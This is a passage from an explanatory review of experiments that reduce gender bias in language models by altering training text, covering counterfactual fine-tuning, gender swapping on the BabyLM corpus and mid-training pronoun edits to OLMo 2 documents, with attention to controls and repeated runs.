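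The biographies also had equal numbers of women and men in each occupation from the start, so the classifier's bias could not have come from a surplus of male surgeons in its 300 examples. It must have come from differences in wording, which GenWriter was designed to address, or from associations that BERT had learned earlier. Every biography has a correct occupation, so the outcome was also easier to measure than the choice of pronoun for an unnamed engineer, which has no correct answer.

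The study covers only two occupations, and Soundararajan and Delany do not report results from repeated training runs. With 300 examples, a different selection of biographies might give a noticeably different result.

### Changing the text during pretraining

If fine-tuning comes too late to undo what a model has learned, researchers can instead change the text used in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from most of its data. Recent pretraining experiments have mostly tested gender swapping. Schaefer and Roberts trained BERT on partly neutralised medical abstracts, but they measured only how often it chose "they".

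In a 2026 study, Trhlik and colleagues trained small models from scratch on the BabyLM corpus. Adding gender-swapped copies of sentences enlarged the corpus, so they also trained a control on the original corpus plus an equal number of duplicated sentences. They measured bias by averaging scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

The control model was only slightly less biased than a model trained on the original corpus, while the model trained on swapped text was clearly less biased. Both models lost about the same amount of language ability, so the repetition caused the loss, not the swapping. Training from four random starting points gave similar results. This is stronger evidence than the fine-tuning studies provide, because the control and the repeated runs rule out two of the main alternative explanations.

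Most of the models' bias appeared early in training, while their language ability improved more slowly. This supports changing the text before training begins.

In another experiment in the study, Trhlik and colleagues removed toxic language in two ways, by deleting toxic sentences and by having Llama 3.3 rewrite them. Deleting the sentences reduced bias considerably, but rewriting them reduced it only a little. They suggest that the rewritten sentences may have brought Llama's own style and biases into the corpus. A gender-neutral rewrite by a language model could also introduce that model's biases, and a count of gendered terms would not reveal them.

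Swapping also works partway through the training of larger models. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, used OLMo 2, whose developers have published its training text and saved copies of the model from different stages. This allowed the team to go back to an early stage and repeat a short stretch of training with altered documents. They did this with versions of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters:

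1. They tested the model on pairs of sentences from WinoBias, such as one about a developer and a designer in which "she" refers to one of them. They selected the pairs that the model understood only when the pronoun matched the stereotype.
2. They found the training documents that mentioned the jobs in those pairs.
3. They changed the pronouns in these documents to the gender that contradicted the stereotype.
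4. They repeated the training with the altered documents, and separately with the original ones, three times each.

The altered documents reduced the bias in both models, for stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs. The control was essential because the team had selected sentences on which the model was biased at one moment, and some of that bias would have been due to chance and would have shrunk with any retraining. Nadkarni and colleagues found that even exact repetitions of the training gave different results, which is another reason to be cautious about experiments with a single run.

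The altered documents contained direct counterexamples, such as "she" in a document about developers, which neutral text would not. Neither study therefore shows whether removing the pronouns would work as well as reversing them. The method of Trhlik and colleagues would make this practical to test, because each training run took just over 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for a standard BERT model. Researchers could train one model on the original BabyLM corpus, one on a neutral version and one on a version with equally extensive edits unrelated to gender, and repeat each run several times.
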